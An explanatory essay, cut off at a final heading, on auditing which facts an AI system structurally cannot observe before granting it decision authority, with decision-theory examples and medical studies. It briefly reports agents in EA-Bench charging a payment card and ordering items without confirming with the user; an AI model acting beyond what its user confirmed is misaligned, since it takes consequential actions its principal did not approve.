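# Assessing what information an AI system structurally lacks before granting it decision authority

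## What it means for an AI system to lack a source of information

If an important fact never reaches an AI system, the system can be accurate on average and still get a case badly wrong, and its accuracy score will count the error without showing its cause. For example, hospitals use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score to assess the risk to patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. The score combines nine inputs, including blood pressure, pulse and two blood tests, and clinical guidelines advise that a patient who scores 0 or 1 can safely go home. The inputs don't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which raise the risk of severe bleeding, but a doctor can ask the patient about them.

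The score is hardly AI by present standards, since a nurse can work it out on paper, but its simplicity makes the problem easier to see. Refining the arithmetic will never reveal which tablets the patient takes. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) judged the score arguably more accurate than physicians' own decisions to admit or discharge, but their statistical test showed that the physicians were using information the score lacks. They concluded that accuracy alone does not justify automating the decision.

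An observation channel is any route by which a fact about the case can reach the decision-maker, such as a sensor, a record, an answer to a question or a physical examination. A structural gap is a channel that the deployment does not provide, so improving the model's use of its existing inputs cannot supply the missing fact. Because the gap depends on the particular deployment, studying the model alone will not reveal it. For example, a language model that reads only a referral letter may have no way to learn about the blood thinners, but the same model could ask about them in a conversation with the patient.

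### Problems that look similar

A degraded channel exists but is temporarily or partly unusable. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras alone, and cameras perform poorly in glare and dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), an investigation summary from the US road-safety regulator, describes crashes in which the software failed to detect that its view was impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. The lack of radar, by contrast, is a structural gap. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras only in mid-2021, and a car that does not use radar lacks that channel in all weather, whereas a camera facing a low sun recovers once the car turns away from it.

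Information can also reach a system and make no difference, in which case it is unused information. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 failed runs by an AI agent on each of two benchmarks. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to software. They checked whether the agent already had the information it needed when it took the wrong action. It did in 20 of the 30 failures on simulated household tasks and in 10 of the 30 on tasks in everyday apps. These proportions are rough because the samples are small and another language model labelled the app failures.

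Missing entries in a dataset are a more familiar problem than structural gaps. Suppose the hospital's software does have a field for blood thinners, but the field is blank for one patient. Alur and colleagues suggest this can happen when a patient has had little contact with the health system. Software can flag the blank or estimate the value from similar patients whose records are complete. With a structural gap, there is no field for the information, so every row of the table looks full and no other patient's record holds the missing item.

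A system may also lack skill, meaning that it receives the relevant facts and still chooses badly. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) documents this in models built for fast decisions. In one of its tests, a system called OpenAI Decisions made 250 errors, and in 232 of them it had all four of the relevant facts right. Appending the relevant facts to the request raised the share of correct decisions from 79% to 96%. In a case like this, lack of skill is hard to distinguish from unused information. The distinction matters little in practice, because a better model or prompt might fix either problem but will not fix a structural gap.

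### Which gaps a system can close

An AI system may be able to obtain a fact it lacks at the start. If the deployment lets the system ask a question, open a file or order a test, it has a channel to that fact, and the remaining issue is whether the system uses it.

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models plan when they must ask for missing facts. They gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses, and withheld several facts from each task. A simulated operator, calibrated on sessions with 19 human participants, held the missing facts and would answer questions about specific objects. In a second condition, the models received every fact at the start. Comparing the two conditions separates the effect of missing information from that of lack of skill. The researchers scored each plan from 0 (optimal)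 to 1 (unworkable). GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four, averaged 0.03 when it had all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask for them, and 58% of its first plans in the asking condition were unworkable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 0.59 on one group of larger tasks even with every fact supplied, so more information would not have fixed those plans.

The models generally asked questions, but did not target them well at the facts that mattered. The three that asked regularly learned between 39% and 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and between 32% and 41% of similar-sounding facts that would not. After a wrong plan, 43% of the human participants' replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would have corrected it. Giving a system a way to ask questions therefore removes the structural gap but does not ensure that the system learns the missing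 fact.

Some agents don't ask for or look up missing information even when the deployment gives them a way to get it. In *EA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents working from imperfect instructions, one agent charged a payment card without confirming that it was the one the user meant. Another ordered four camping pads after deciding on its own that a companion's conditional promise to bring some did not count. Both passed the same tasks when they had full information. Jiang and colleagues found a related failure in an agent that had to delete a payment card from several apps. It deleted the card from one and never looked in the others.

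Other gaps remain no matter what the system asks. In a text chat, a patient can usefully describe abdominal pain, but the system cannot learn what a doctor would feel by pressing on the abdomen. Someone has to change the deployment to close that gap, for instance by sending the patient to a clinic or giving a person on site part of the decision. The blood-thinner case is easier because adding one question to the score, and a rule for using the answer, would close the gap.

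### Levels of decision authority

Decision authority is the right to decide what to do. It ranges from advising, through acting subject to someone's approval or veto, to acting alone. Engineers have graded automation this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. For AI agents, the framework adopts five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), each named after the user's remaining role. The table applies these levels to the bleeding patient, with the doctor as the user and a system that has no channel for information about medication.

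| Role of the user | Who does what | How the blood thinners can still affect the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs the work; the system helps on request | The doctor asks the patient and treats the score as one consideration |
| Collaborator | Both plan and act; the user can take over | The doctor asks while doing their share of the assessment |
| Consultant | The system leads and consults the user | The doctor mentions them, or the system happens to ask the doctor |
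| Approver | The system acts, but stops when stuck or when an action needs sign-off | Discharge needs sign-off, and the doctor checks with the patient before giving it |
| Observer | The system acts alone; the user can watch or switch it off | They cannot, unless the doctor shuts the system down in time |

The system lacks the same information in every row of the table. In the top row this is close to harmless, because a person who can ask the patient makes the decision. In the bottom row the system sends the patient home without that check. Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. Greater accuracy alone is therefore not a reason to move a system down the table.

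Decisions about eligibility, such as those on benefits and licenses, carry the same risk. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) tested language models on adjudication cases, some of which lacked one to four critical facts and should have been deferred. Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, returned "Ineligible" in 94 of 139 such cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. Newer models may defer more often. When a model fails to defer, a caseworker can still phone the applicant for the missing facts if the output is a draft, but if the output is the decision, the applicant has been refused for no reason.

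A human reviewer is a safeguard against missing information only if the reviewer has a source of information that the system lacks. Utah is testing this. The state lets the company Doctronic use an AI system to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August. In the first phase of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner must authorize every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommended renewals over the first five months. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as confirmatory lab results, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians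 mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, "based on the information the AI had gathered".

A physician who reads only what the system collected shares the system's gaps, so agreement between them cannot reveal a fact that both lack. The requests for lab results are arguably the more useful finding, since they point to a source of information that some physicians thought the decision needed. The American College of Physicians (ACP) raised a similar objection in a letter to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board, arguing that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

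Later phases loosen the review, though accounts of the second phase differ. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes a contract under which physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it is made, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample. Either way, most renewals could reach the pharmacy before any physician has reviewed them.

### The proposal

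The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the Doctronic pilot should go ahead only with access to the patient's existing health record from an in-person provider. It weighs the advantages of access against the information that US clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. This seems the right comparison, because a clinician who renews without the record lacks the same information, and the realistic alternative to an AI system is rarely a decision-maker who has every fact.

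The proposal is to ask that kind of question routinely. Before an organisation grants an AI system authority over a class of decisions, it would list what the system cannot observe and score how accurately the system decides. It would use both results to limit the system's authority. This is not an established standard, and the audit would have to borrow its steps from methods researchers developed for other purposes.

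Two papers support parts of this reasoning. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that failures can arise in data collection or system integration, which evaluations of the model alone do not cover. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of hiring systems, argues that a system's readiness depends on its configuration and on how much is delegated to it, and that delegating more requires further evidence.

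Existing schemes for authorizing AI systems are similar to the proposal but don't include it. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that authority should be granted to a deployment in a given domain, never to a model in general. Their checklist has six items: how much real use falls within the authorized domain, whether anyone can check the outputs, monitoring, a named responsible party, a route of appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. A zero on any required item blocks authorization. A discharge system with no way to receive information about blood thinners could pass all six, although monitoring might eventually reveal the problem. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy for a given set of tools and environment. But the evaluation they sketch starts with no user involvement and adds some only if the agent misses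 a chosen score. An agent that reached that score on tasks that supply every necessary fact would be rated fully autonomous.

There is no end to the things a system cannot observe, but most of them do not matter, and Tang and colleagues show what it takes to identify those that do. For each withheld fact, they computed the loss that the safest plan could still incur if the planner did not know whether the fact held. Where that loss is zero, the same plan is best either way. In a task with two vehicles, a 10:00 deadline for the first vehicle's return changes the best plan, but a 10:40 deadline for the second does not. The facts also interact. A 25-minute limit on rides makes no difference by itself, but it does once the other withheld facts apply, so an auditor who ruled out facts one at a time could discard something important. The researchers could calculate these losses only because they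 had written down the complete problem and could run a solver on it. A hospital has no such complete description of its patients, so an auditor there would have to estimate how much loss each missing source of information could cause.

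## What a missing source costs: theory and a worked example

To estimate how much loss a missing source of information could cause, an auditor needs a definition of the source's value. Decision theory defines it using four terms. The state is the fact that determines which decision is right, such as whether a caller with abdominal pain needs surgery. A signal is anything the decision-maker observes that bears on the state. The action is what the decision-maker chooses, and the loss is a number for how bad that action is in that state.

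The decision-maker doesn't know the state, so the best available rule is to pick, for each signal, the action with the lowest expected loss. Averaging over all the signals gives the lowest expected loss that anyone could achieve with that source. The value of information is the difference between two of these minimums:

value of a channel = lowest expected loss without it − lowest expected loss with it

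*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and notes that the value is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore a signal, and that it is an upper limit, because it assumes the decision-maker uses the signal as well as possible.

### The palpation example

Suppose an AI system decides by telephone which callers with abdominal pain should go to hospital. Consider a group of callers who give the same answers to every question, 5% of whom need surgery. We assign a loss of 100 to keeping a caller who needs surgery at home, 10 to referring one who doesn't, and 0 to a correct decision. These numbers are illustrative.

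If the system keeps everyone at home, the expected loss per caller is 5% of 100, or 5. If it refers everyone, the loss is 95% of 10, or 9.5. Keeping everyone at home is therefore the best rule, and it is right for 95% of callers.

Now suppose a clinician can press on the abdomen (palpation). The result is positive for 80% of the patients who need surgery (the sensitivity) and negative for 90% of those who don't (the specificity). The table shows what happens to 1,000 callers under the best rule with and without palpation.

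| | Without palpation: everyone stays home | With palpation: refer if positive |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical cases referred | 0 | 40 |
| Surgical cases missed | 50 | 10 |
| Needless referrals | 0 | 95 |
| Correctly kept at home | 950 | 855 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 89.5% |
| Loss per caller | 5 | 1.95 |

Palpation is worth 3.05 per caller, so it is justified only if its burden per caller, in the same units, is no greater than that. A perfect test would be worth 5.

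The worse arrangement has the higher accuracy because a missed case and a needless referral each count as one error. Palpation prevents 40 missed cases and adds 95 needless referrals, so the number of errors rises while the loss falls by 61%. Someone who cared only about accuracy would conclude that palpation is useless, because "no surgery" is still the more likely answer after a positive result, when the chance that the caller needs surgery is only 30%.

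Scoring the predicted probabilities instead of the decisions gives the correct order. With palpation, the mean squared error of the best prediction falls from 0.0475 to 0.038. But this 20% fall greatly understates the benefit, because squared error doesn't reflect that a missed case is ten times as bad as a needless referral.

The same reversal appears in hospital data. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, compared emergency physicians with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, using records of 3,617 bleeding patients. The physicians admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients turned out to need it, so their accuracy was 55%. Admitting only patients who scored above 7 raised accuracy to 79%, but that rule admitted 73% of the patients who needed it, compared with 99% for the physicians. If errors are weighted as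 in the palpation example, the more accurate rule has roughly two and a half times the physicians' loss.

However, a more cautious rule, which admits everyone who scores above 2, has about the same loss as the physicians at these costs, so their extra information does not explain that gap. The value of information measures what a source could save, which can be more than the people who have it actually save.

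### When a channel is worth nothing

A channel has value only if one of its possible results would change the action. In the example, referral is worthwhile when the chance of needing surgery is above 9.1% (1 in 11), the point at which the two actions have equal expected losses. A positive palpation changes the decision because it raises the chance from 5% to 30%.

If only 1% of the callers needed surgery, a positive result would raise the chance to 7.5%. Everyone would still stay at home, so palpation would be worth nothing. It would also be worth nothing if the share needing surgery stayed at its original level but a missed case carried a loss of 1,000 instead of 100. The best rule would then refer every caller, because even a negative result would leave a 1.2% chance of needing surgery, which would be too high to accept. So a missing channel can be harmless even when the stakes are very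 high.

The value of a channel therefore depends on the decision. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) studied when one source is better than another for every decision. He used "experiment" for any source of signals, described by the probability of each signal in each state. One experiment is more informative than another if, for any set of actions and losses, a decision-maker using the first can achieve every pattern of expected losses that the second allows.

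Blackwell connected this to a purely statistical condition, which is that you can imitate the weaker experiment by randomly scrambling the result of the stronger one without knowing the state. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, calls this garbling. Blackwell proved that if garbling the first experiment can produce the second, the first is more informative. In 1951 he could prove the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved it for any experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. In the economic terms of QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, every decision-maker who uses Bayes' rule does at least as well with one signal as with another exactly when adding randomness to the first can produce the second.

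A telephone call plus palpation is therefore at least as good as a call alone for every decision, because ignoring the palpation result leaves the call. But Blackwell's ordering often doesn't rank two different channels. Suppose a blood test has 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity. If the loss from a missed case is 100, the expected loss is 4.05 with the blood test and 1.95 with palpation. If the loss from a missed case is 1,000, those figures become 6.3 and 9.5. An auditor therefore can't rank missing channels by importance once and apply that ranking to every deployment.

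### The floor on loss

A system that has only the call cannot distinguish between callers who sound alike, so any model that receives the same answers must treat these callers the same way. The lowest loss it can achieve is 5, by keeping them all at home. Referring them all gives a loss of 9.5, and referring some at random gives a loss in between.

This calculation does not depend on model size or the amount of training data. More data would improve the estimate of the 5%, but would not help the model identify which callers are in it. The floor for a whole deployment is the average loss from taking the best single action for each group of indistinguishable cases, weighted by how common each group is.

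The system's own confidence won't reveal the problem either. An ideal system would estimate a 5% chance of needing surgery for every caller in the group, and 5% of them would need it. Its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, but it would still miss all 50 surgical cases in every 1,000 callers.

Real patients rarely fall into such neat groups. When Alur and colleagues sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the score's nine inputs, they got 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. They therefore also used a looser definition, which puts patients together if no model in a chosen class can usefully separate them. With simple decision trees as the class, this produced seven groups. They proved that, within such a group, a simple regression on an expert's judgment has a lower squared error than any model in the class if the judgment covaries strongly enough with the outcome.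 The error is lower by at least four times the square of that covariance, minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping.

The looser definition is practical, but meeting it is weaker evidence that information is missing. A larger model might separate two patients whom a simple decision tree cannot, if their inputs differ at all. Only cases with identical inputs set a minimum error that holds for every model. So an auditor who finds that one class of models has stopped improving has not yet shown that a channel is missing. A later section covers the statistical test that Alur and colleagues built to detect private information in decision records.

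### Whether other inputs can stand in

Models are good at exploiting correlations, so a system can sometimes do without palpation if something the caller says predicts what palpation would find. Börgers defines one experiment as making another redundant if adding the second never improves the losses a decision-maker can achieve, whatever the decision. A missing channel is therefore redundant only if its result would add no information about the state beyond what the system's existing inputs provide, and a correlation with those inputs does not guarantee this.

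Suppose the telephone service asks callers to press on their own abdomen and say whether it hurts. The answer is yes for 70% of those who need surgery and no for 80% of those who don't, and its errors are unrelated to those of palpation. The losses are then:

| What the decision-maker has | Loss per caller |
|---|---|
| The original call | 5 |
| The call and the caller's own pressing | 3.4 |
| The call and palpation | 1.95 |
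| All three | 1.95 |

The new question recovers about half of what palpation would save. Palpation is then worth 1.45 instead of 3.05, so the gap is smaller but still there. If the caller's answer always matched what the clinician would find, palpation would be redundant and the gap would not matter. The last row shows that once a clinician has palpated the abdomen, the caller's answer never changes the action, so it adds nothing to this decision even though it is informative.

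The bleeding score probably has a partial substitute of this kind. Heart failure is one of its inputs, and patients with heart failure are more likely than others to take blood thinners, so a model trained on those inputs would capture part of the risk. But it would still produce the same output for two patients who match on all nine inputs, even if only one of them takes blood thinners.

A substitute also works only as long as the correlation lasts. Callers who take a painkiller before phoning may report no pain when they press. If that habit spreads, the question becomes less useful, and a service that never examines anyone has no direct way to notice. Anyone who claims that the existing inputs make up for a missing one should therefore have to show it on cases like those the system will decide, where somebody recorded the missing fact.

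### What an AI adds to what a person knows

So far there has been only one decision-maker, but many deployments also involve a person, who may have channels the system lacks. Amin and colleagues distinguish the value of an AI's output on its own from the value it adds to what the person already knows. The added value is the person's lowest expected loss without the AI minus their lowest expected loss with it. They prove that the ratio of the added value to the standalone value can be any number from zero upwards.

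An AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be valuable to a novice but add almost nothing for the expert. Two weak sources, however, can be decisive together. In the paper's example, a disease affects 0.1% of patients. A clinician and an AI, using independent evidence, each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. If treatment requires a probability of, say, 50%, either source alone has no value because one flag can't justify treatment, but two flags can.

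A benchmark that tests the AI by itself measures the standalone value. A better score may come from improvement on evidence the person already has, which would barely help the person's decisions. Likewise, in an audit of missing channels, the relevant figure is what the channel would add to the information already available.

People also combine sources badly. Amin and colleagues model a person who treats the AI's advice as independent evidence, even though it partly rests on facts the person has already taken into account. They represent the available evidence as many small cues of equal strength, and measure overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The AI's advice always helps if the overlap is below half, but above half, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because double counting does more harm than the new evidence does good.

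They conclude that as AI improves, it will eventually do better alone than as an adviser to such a person. This seems too strong where the AI has a structural gap. In their model, the AI improves by taking in more cues, but only from an accessible pool that excludes, for example, some physical observations made in real time. Rearranging their formulas shows that the AI alone can beat the assisted person only if it has more than half of the cues that the person has. If a clinician relies mainly on things the AI cannot observe, the AI alone will never do better unless someone widens the pool by adding a sensor or another channel. In the same model, a person who combined the evidence correctly would always be worth keeping.

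### Handing cases over

Sometimes a person cannot review the AI's choice and must either decide a case or hand it over entirely. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models this situation. The person and the AI observe different features, so cases that look alike to one may look different to the other. The person hands over a group of cases that look alike to them if the AI's expected loss on that group is lower than their own.

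The example is a table of 16 equally likely cases. The person is given only a case's row, and the machine only its column. Each entry is the correct action for that case, expressed as a number, and the loss is the squared difference between the action taken and the correct one.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
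| Row C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Acting alone, the person does best by choosing the average of each row, with a mean loss of 204. A machine that chooses the average of each column has a mean loss of 202. If the person keeps row C, where the answer is always 40, and hands the rest to the machine, the mean loss falls to 54.5.

The designer can improve on this by ignoring row C, since the machine will never receive those cases. Averaging each column over the other three rows gives a second machine that reduces the team's loss to 5.3. On its own, this machine is worse than the first, with a mean loss of 268, because it does very badly in row C. A designer who tested each machine alone would therefore reject the better partner. The remaining loss of 5.3 is due to the lack of communication, because anyone who knew both the row and the column would always choose correctly.

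Greenwood and colleagues show that the advantage of designing a machine for the cases people will hand over to it can be arbitrarily large. Finding the best design is NP-hard in general, but efficient methods exist for some simpler versions of the problem, such as when the machine has only a few features that the person lacks. Retraining the machine on the cases people hand over improves the team's performance but may not produce the best design. They also show that a machine built to attract as many handovers as possible can be arbitrarily worse for the team than the best one. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence that a system should have authority over the cases it gets.

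The model's main assumption is that people know for which groups the machine does better than they do. That may be reasonable for shopping, where a poor choice becomes obvious fairly quickly. It is harder to accept for a telephone service that rarely learns what happened to the callers it kept at home.

### Who controls the decision

The person who has the right to decide may have little influence on the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior can overrule a subordinate but must spend effort to learn about the options. A superior who has learned nothing does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes if their goals are reasonably similar, because any other choice would probably be worse. A superior who has too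 many decisions to review, or too little time for each, loses real authority to the subordinate even though the formal rules stay the same.

In the palpation example, suppose a nurse must approve each of the system's recommendations. If the nurse only reads the call transcript, they have the same information as the system, and the lowest possible loss is still 5. If the nurse examines a random 20% of callers and follows the result, the loss falls to 4.39. It reaches 1.95 only if the nurse examines everyone. The nurse has formal authority in all three arrangements, so an organization chart would not show the difference.

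Giving authority to an AI may also change how hard people look for the best option. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to study this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a person chooses how much effort to put into finding the best option, while an AI finds it with a fixed probability and without effort. The person works at least as hard when they hold authority as when the AI does, because effort is less rewarding if the AI will often make the decision anyway. A better AI reduces the person's effort under either arrangement.

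The reduction in the person's effort can outweigh the AI's contribution. In one version of the model, the person's goals fully match the organization's, and without an AI the person always finds the best option. With an AI that finds it half the time, the person makes half the effort, and the chance that at least one of them finds it drops to 75%. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organization may prefer a less reliable AI even when it could have a more reliable one.

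This is theory with no data behind it, and the size of the effect depends on how strongly people respond. The model also assumes that the AI either finds the best option or learns nothing, in which case the person's suggestion goes through. This assumption matters for structural gaps because a telephone system that cannot palpate gives a recommendation for every caller, including those it is wrong about, so the nurse's knowledge may never be used. If nurses respond by examining fewer callers, granting the authority the audit supported could cause a channel that was in use during the audit to fall out of use.

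### How much to delegate

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) treats decision authority as a weight between 0 and 1. The organization acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from an independently validated process, and adjusts the weight as evidence about the AI accumulates. The method keeps the AI's reported confidence separate from the organization's trust in it, which is sensible because a well-calibrated system can have a large gap. Dixon tested it mainly in simulations and on historical market data. Averaging suits quantities such as the size of an investment better than a choice between hospital and home. It also can't make up for a missing channel if the validated process lacks the same one.

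The alternative is to delegate some kinds of decision and keep others. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares this with letting an AI decide everything. When the person and the AI share goals, handing over every possible decision is rational only if the person totally trusts the AI's estimates, meaning that whenever the person learns that the AI expects a quantity to be at least some amount, the person expects so too. A nurse who has just found a positive result on palpation does not meet this condition, because the system puts the chance of surgery at 5% and the nurse at 30%.

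Delegating a particular class of decisions requires much less. For callers with a 1% chance of needing surgery, palpation would not change the action, so its absence is no reason to withhold authority from the system. Herrmann and colleagues add that an AI may be worth using because of its reach, meaning the range of problems it can take on. If the telephone system answers at night, when no clinician is available, those callers would otherwise get no assessment. The system lacks the same information as it does during the day, but the loss from relying on it has to be compared with the loss from leaving those calls unanswered.

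## What remote clinicians cannot observe, and how often the diagnosis changes

The palpation example used made-up numbers, but remote medicine provides real ones. A doctor on a telephone or video call has the same training as a doctor in a clinic but cannot touch or smell the patient, and sees only part of them on video and nothing by telephone. If similar doctors reach a different diagnosis once the patient comes in, missing information is a likely cause. A comparison between a doctor and an AI system is harder to interpret because the two differ in skill as well as in what they observe.

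The results give only a rough idea of how an AI system would perform on the same call. Remote doctors have examined many patients in person, so they know what they cannot observe on a call and can ask a patient to come in. An AI system may not do the same, or it may learn more from the patient's answers than a doctor would, but it is equally unable to feel the patient's abdomen by telephone.

### What telephone and video take away

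A telephone call carries the patient's words and voice. Video adds whatever is in front of the camera.

| What a clinician observes in person | By telephone | By ordinary video |
|---|---|---|
| Touch, such as tenderness or a swelling | Only what the patient or a helper reports | The same, though the clinician can watch and direct |
| Heart, lung and bowel sounds | Nothing, apart from a loud wheeze or cough | The same |
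| The eardrum and throat | Nothing | Perhaps a poor view of the throat |
| Skin, tremor and posture | Only what the patient describes | Visible if the light and camera are good enough |
| Gait | Nothing | Visible if the patient walks in front of the camera |
| Smell | Nothing | Nothing |
| Pulse, blood pressure and temperature | Readings from home equipment, if the patient has any | The same |
| Surroundings and relatives | Background noise | Part of the home, which a clinic visit does not show |

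Clinicians use some of these channels without thinking of them as an examination. *A disembodied voice over the telephone* (Brown, Sanders and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with nine staff at a British geriatric clinic, one of whom judged the progress of Parkinson's disease partly from how patients walked in, whether they offered a hand and how they held a pen. *Communication Challenges and Mitigation Strategies in Primary Care Virtual Consultations* (Alboksmaty, Lunova and colleagues, 2026) draws on focus groups with nine general practitioners (GPs) and 12 patients, in which one GP missed seeing patients walk in and sit down. Smell rarely comes up, but some of the Austrian therapists surveyed for *Remote Psychotherapy during the COVID-19 Pandemic* mentioned it. Of all the respondents, 54% described some loss of sensory perception, mostly involving posture, gesture, breathing and the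 like.

A remote clinician can make up for part of this by asking, but only if the patient knows the relevant facts and is willing to share them. *Challenges of safeguarding via remote consulting during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Dixon, Frost and colleagues, 2022) gives examples where one or both conditions fail, drawn from interviews with 18 GPs in England about safeguarding (protecting children and vulnerable adults from harm). One GP expected to miss needle marks, concealed pregnancies and signs of liver disease such as reddened palms: "Patients don't phone up and say I've got palmar erythema". Another had uncovered severe domestic violence only because she examined a patient who had spent ten minutes talking about a physical symptom. The GP said she would have managed the symptom quite differently by telephone.

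Remote contact also gives clinicians some information that a clinic visit doesn't. Video let some GPs see a patient's home for the first time, and relatives who lived far away could join the geriatric clinic's calls. But staff can stop using a source of information without noticing. The geriatric staff used to take relatives aside, because relatives often gave a different account of how someone with memory problems was coping. When the clinic went remote, it offered relatives a separate phone call instead. One staff member realised during the interview that they had stopped offering this call, and didn't know when.

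A person at the patient's side can sometimes carry out a physical examination under the clinician's direction. *Clinical risk in remote consultations in general practice* (Rosen, Wieringa and colleagues, 2022) drew on interviews with 176 clinicians and 43 patients. A Scottish GP described a video call with a feverish patient who spoke little English. With an interpreter on the line, a relative pressed on the patient's abdomen as the GP directed, and the patient went to hospital. This approach worked but was very slow, and a relative has no training in what to feel for.

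These interviews are good evidence that clinicians rely on a channel, and they are the best way to find channels that nobody records, such as the handshake. They are poor evidence of how often losing a channel changes a diagnosis, because clinicians cannot describe a missed diagnosis they never learned about. Half of the GPs whom Dixon and colleagues interviewed had a specialist role in safeguarding or in the care of excluded groups, so they were probably more alert to these losses than most GPs. The numbers in this literature are also mostly about clinicians rather than patients. *Patients’ and physicians’ experiences with remote consultations in primary care*, a rapid review, cites a survey in which 38% of primary care physicians could not examine patients as fully as they needed to. That figure does not show how many patients got the wrong diagnosis as a result.

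### What an examination adds to the history

Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975), in *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation*, asked physicians at a medical outpatient clinic to write down a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient, and again after the physical examination. In 66 of 80 patients (82.5%), the diagnosis made before the examination matched the one in the patient's file two months later. The study attributed seven of the remaining diagnoses to the examination and seven to laboratory tests.

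Later studies gave similar results. *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?* (Benseñor, 2003) lists outpatient studies from the United States, India and Brazil in which the history accounted for 76% to 79% of diagnoses and the examination for 8% to 12%. The figure depends on the patients. A larger study on the same list, of 630 patients, attributed only 56% of diagnoses to the history. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* cites a study by Leuppi and colleagues in which the history gave the right diagnosis in just 41% of 243 patients with chest symptoms. The examination didn't improve accuracy in that group, so the missing information had to come from tests.

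The design of the 1975 study casts doubt on the conclusion that a telephone service loses about a tenth of diagnoses. The history was taken first, so the study credited it with anything that both the history and the examination would have revealed. That order suits an assessment of a remote service, which still takes a history and needs to know what an examination would add. But the "history" included a letter from a GP who could already have examined the patient. In 37 of the 80 patients, the final diagnosis was the GP's. In two others, the GP had heard a heart murmur that nothing in the patient's account suggested. Some findings from an earlier examination therefore reached the clinic in the letter and counted as history.

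Hampton and colleagues also excluded 40 patients whose GPs had referred them for high blood pressure, because a physical sign had already given the diagnosis. That was reasonable for a study of what happened in the clinic, but an assessment of a service that is the patient's first contact should include them. If we count their diagnoses as made by examination, examination's share of diagnoses rises from 9% to 39%.

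The examination can settle a small share of all diagnoses but a large share of the dangerous ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have something dangerous, and the examination settles the diagnosis for 90 patients, including 30 of those 50. It then settles 9% of all diagnoses and 60% of the dangerous ones. These numbers are invented, and the 1975 study is too small to supply real ones. In that study, all six patients whose diagnosis changed on examination had cardiovascular problems, so they were not a random selection. One patient with suspected heart failure from high blood pressure turned out to have a narrowed heart valve. Another with a suspected clot in a deep leg vein had a superficial inflammation and an arthritic knee. Hampton and colleagues warned against extending their result to emergencies, where physical signs may matter far more.

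Counting changed diagnoses also leaves out the alternatives that an examination rules out. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* found that the examination and urgent laboratory tests did little to generate correct hypotheses but more to eliminate the alternatives. In the 1975 study, the examination made the physician more confident about 19 patients and less confident about six. Such changes in confidence can affect a patient's care even if the diagnosis stays the same. The examination led physicians to revise their plan for seven patients, of whom five then seemed less seriously ill and two more seriously ill.

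At the other extreme, Datta (2021), in *Clinical Skill*, reports that inadequate examination led to a missed or delayed diagnosis in 76% of cases. This figure comes from a collection of cases of inadequate examination, so it describes what tends to go wrong when an examination fails rather than how often examinations fail.

### The Mayo Clinic comparison

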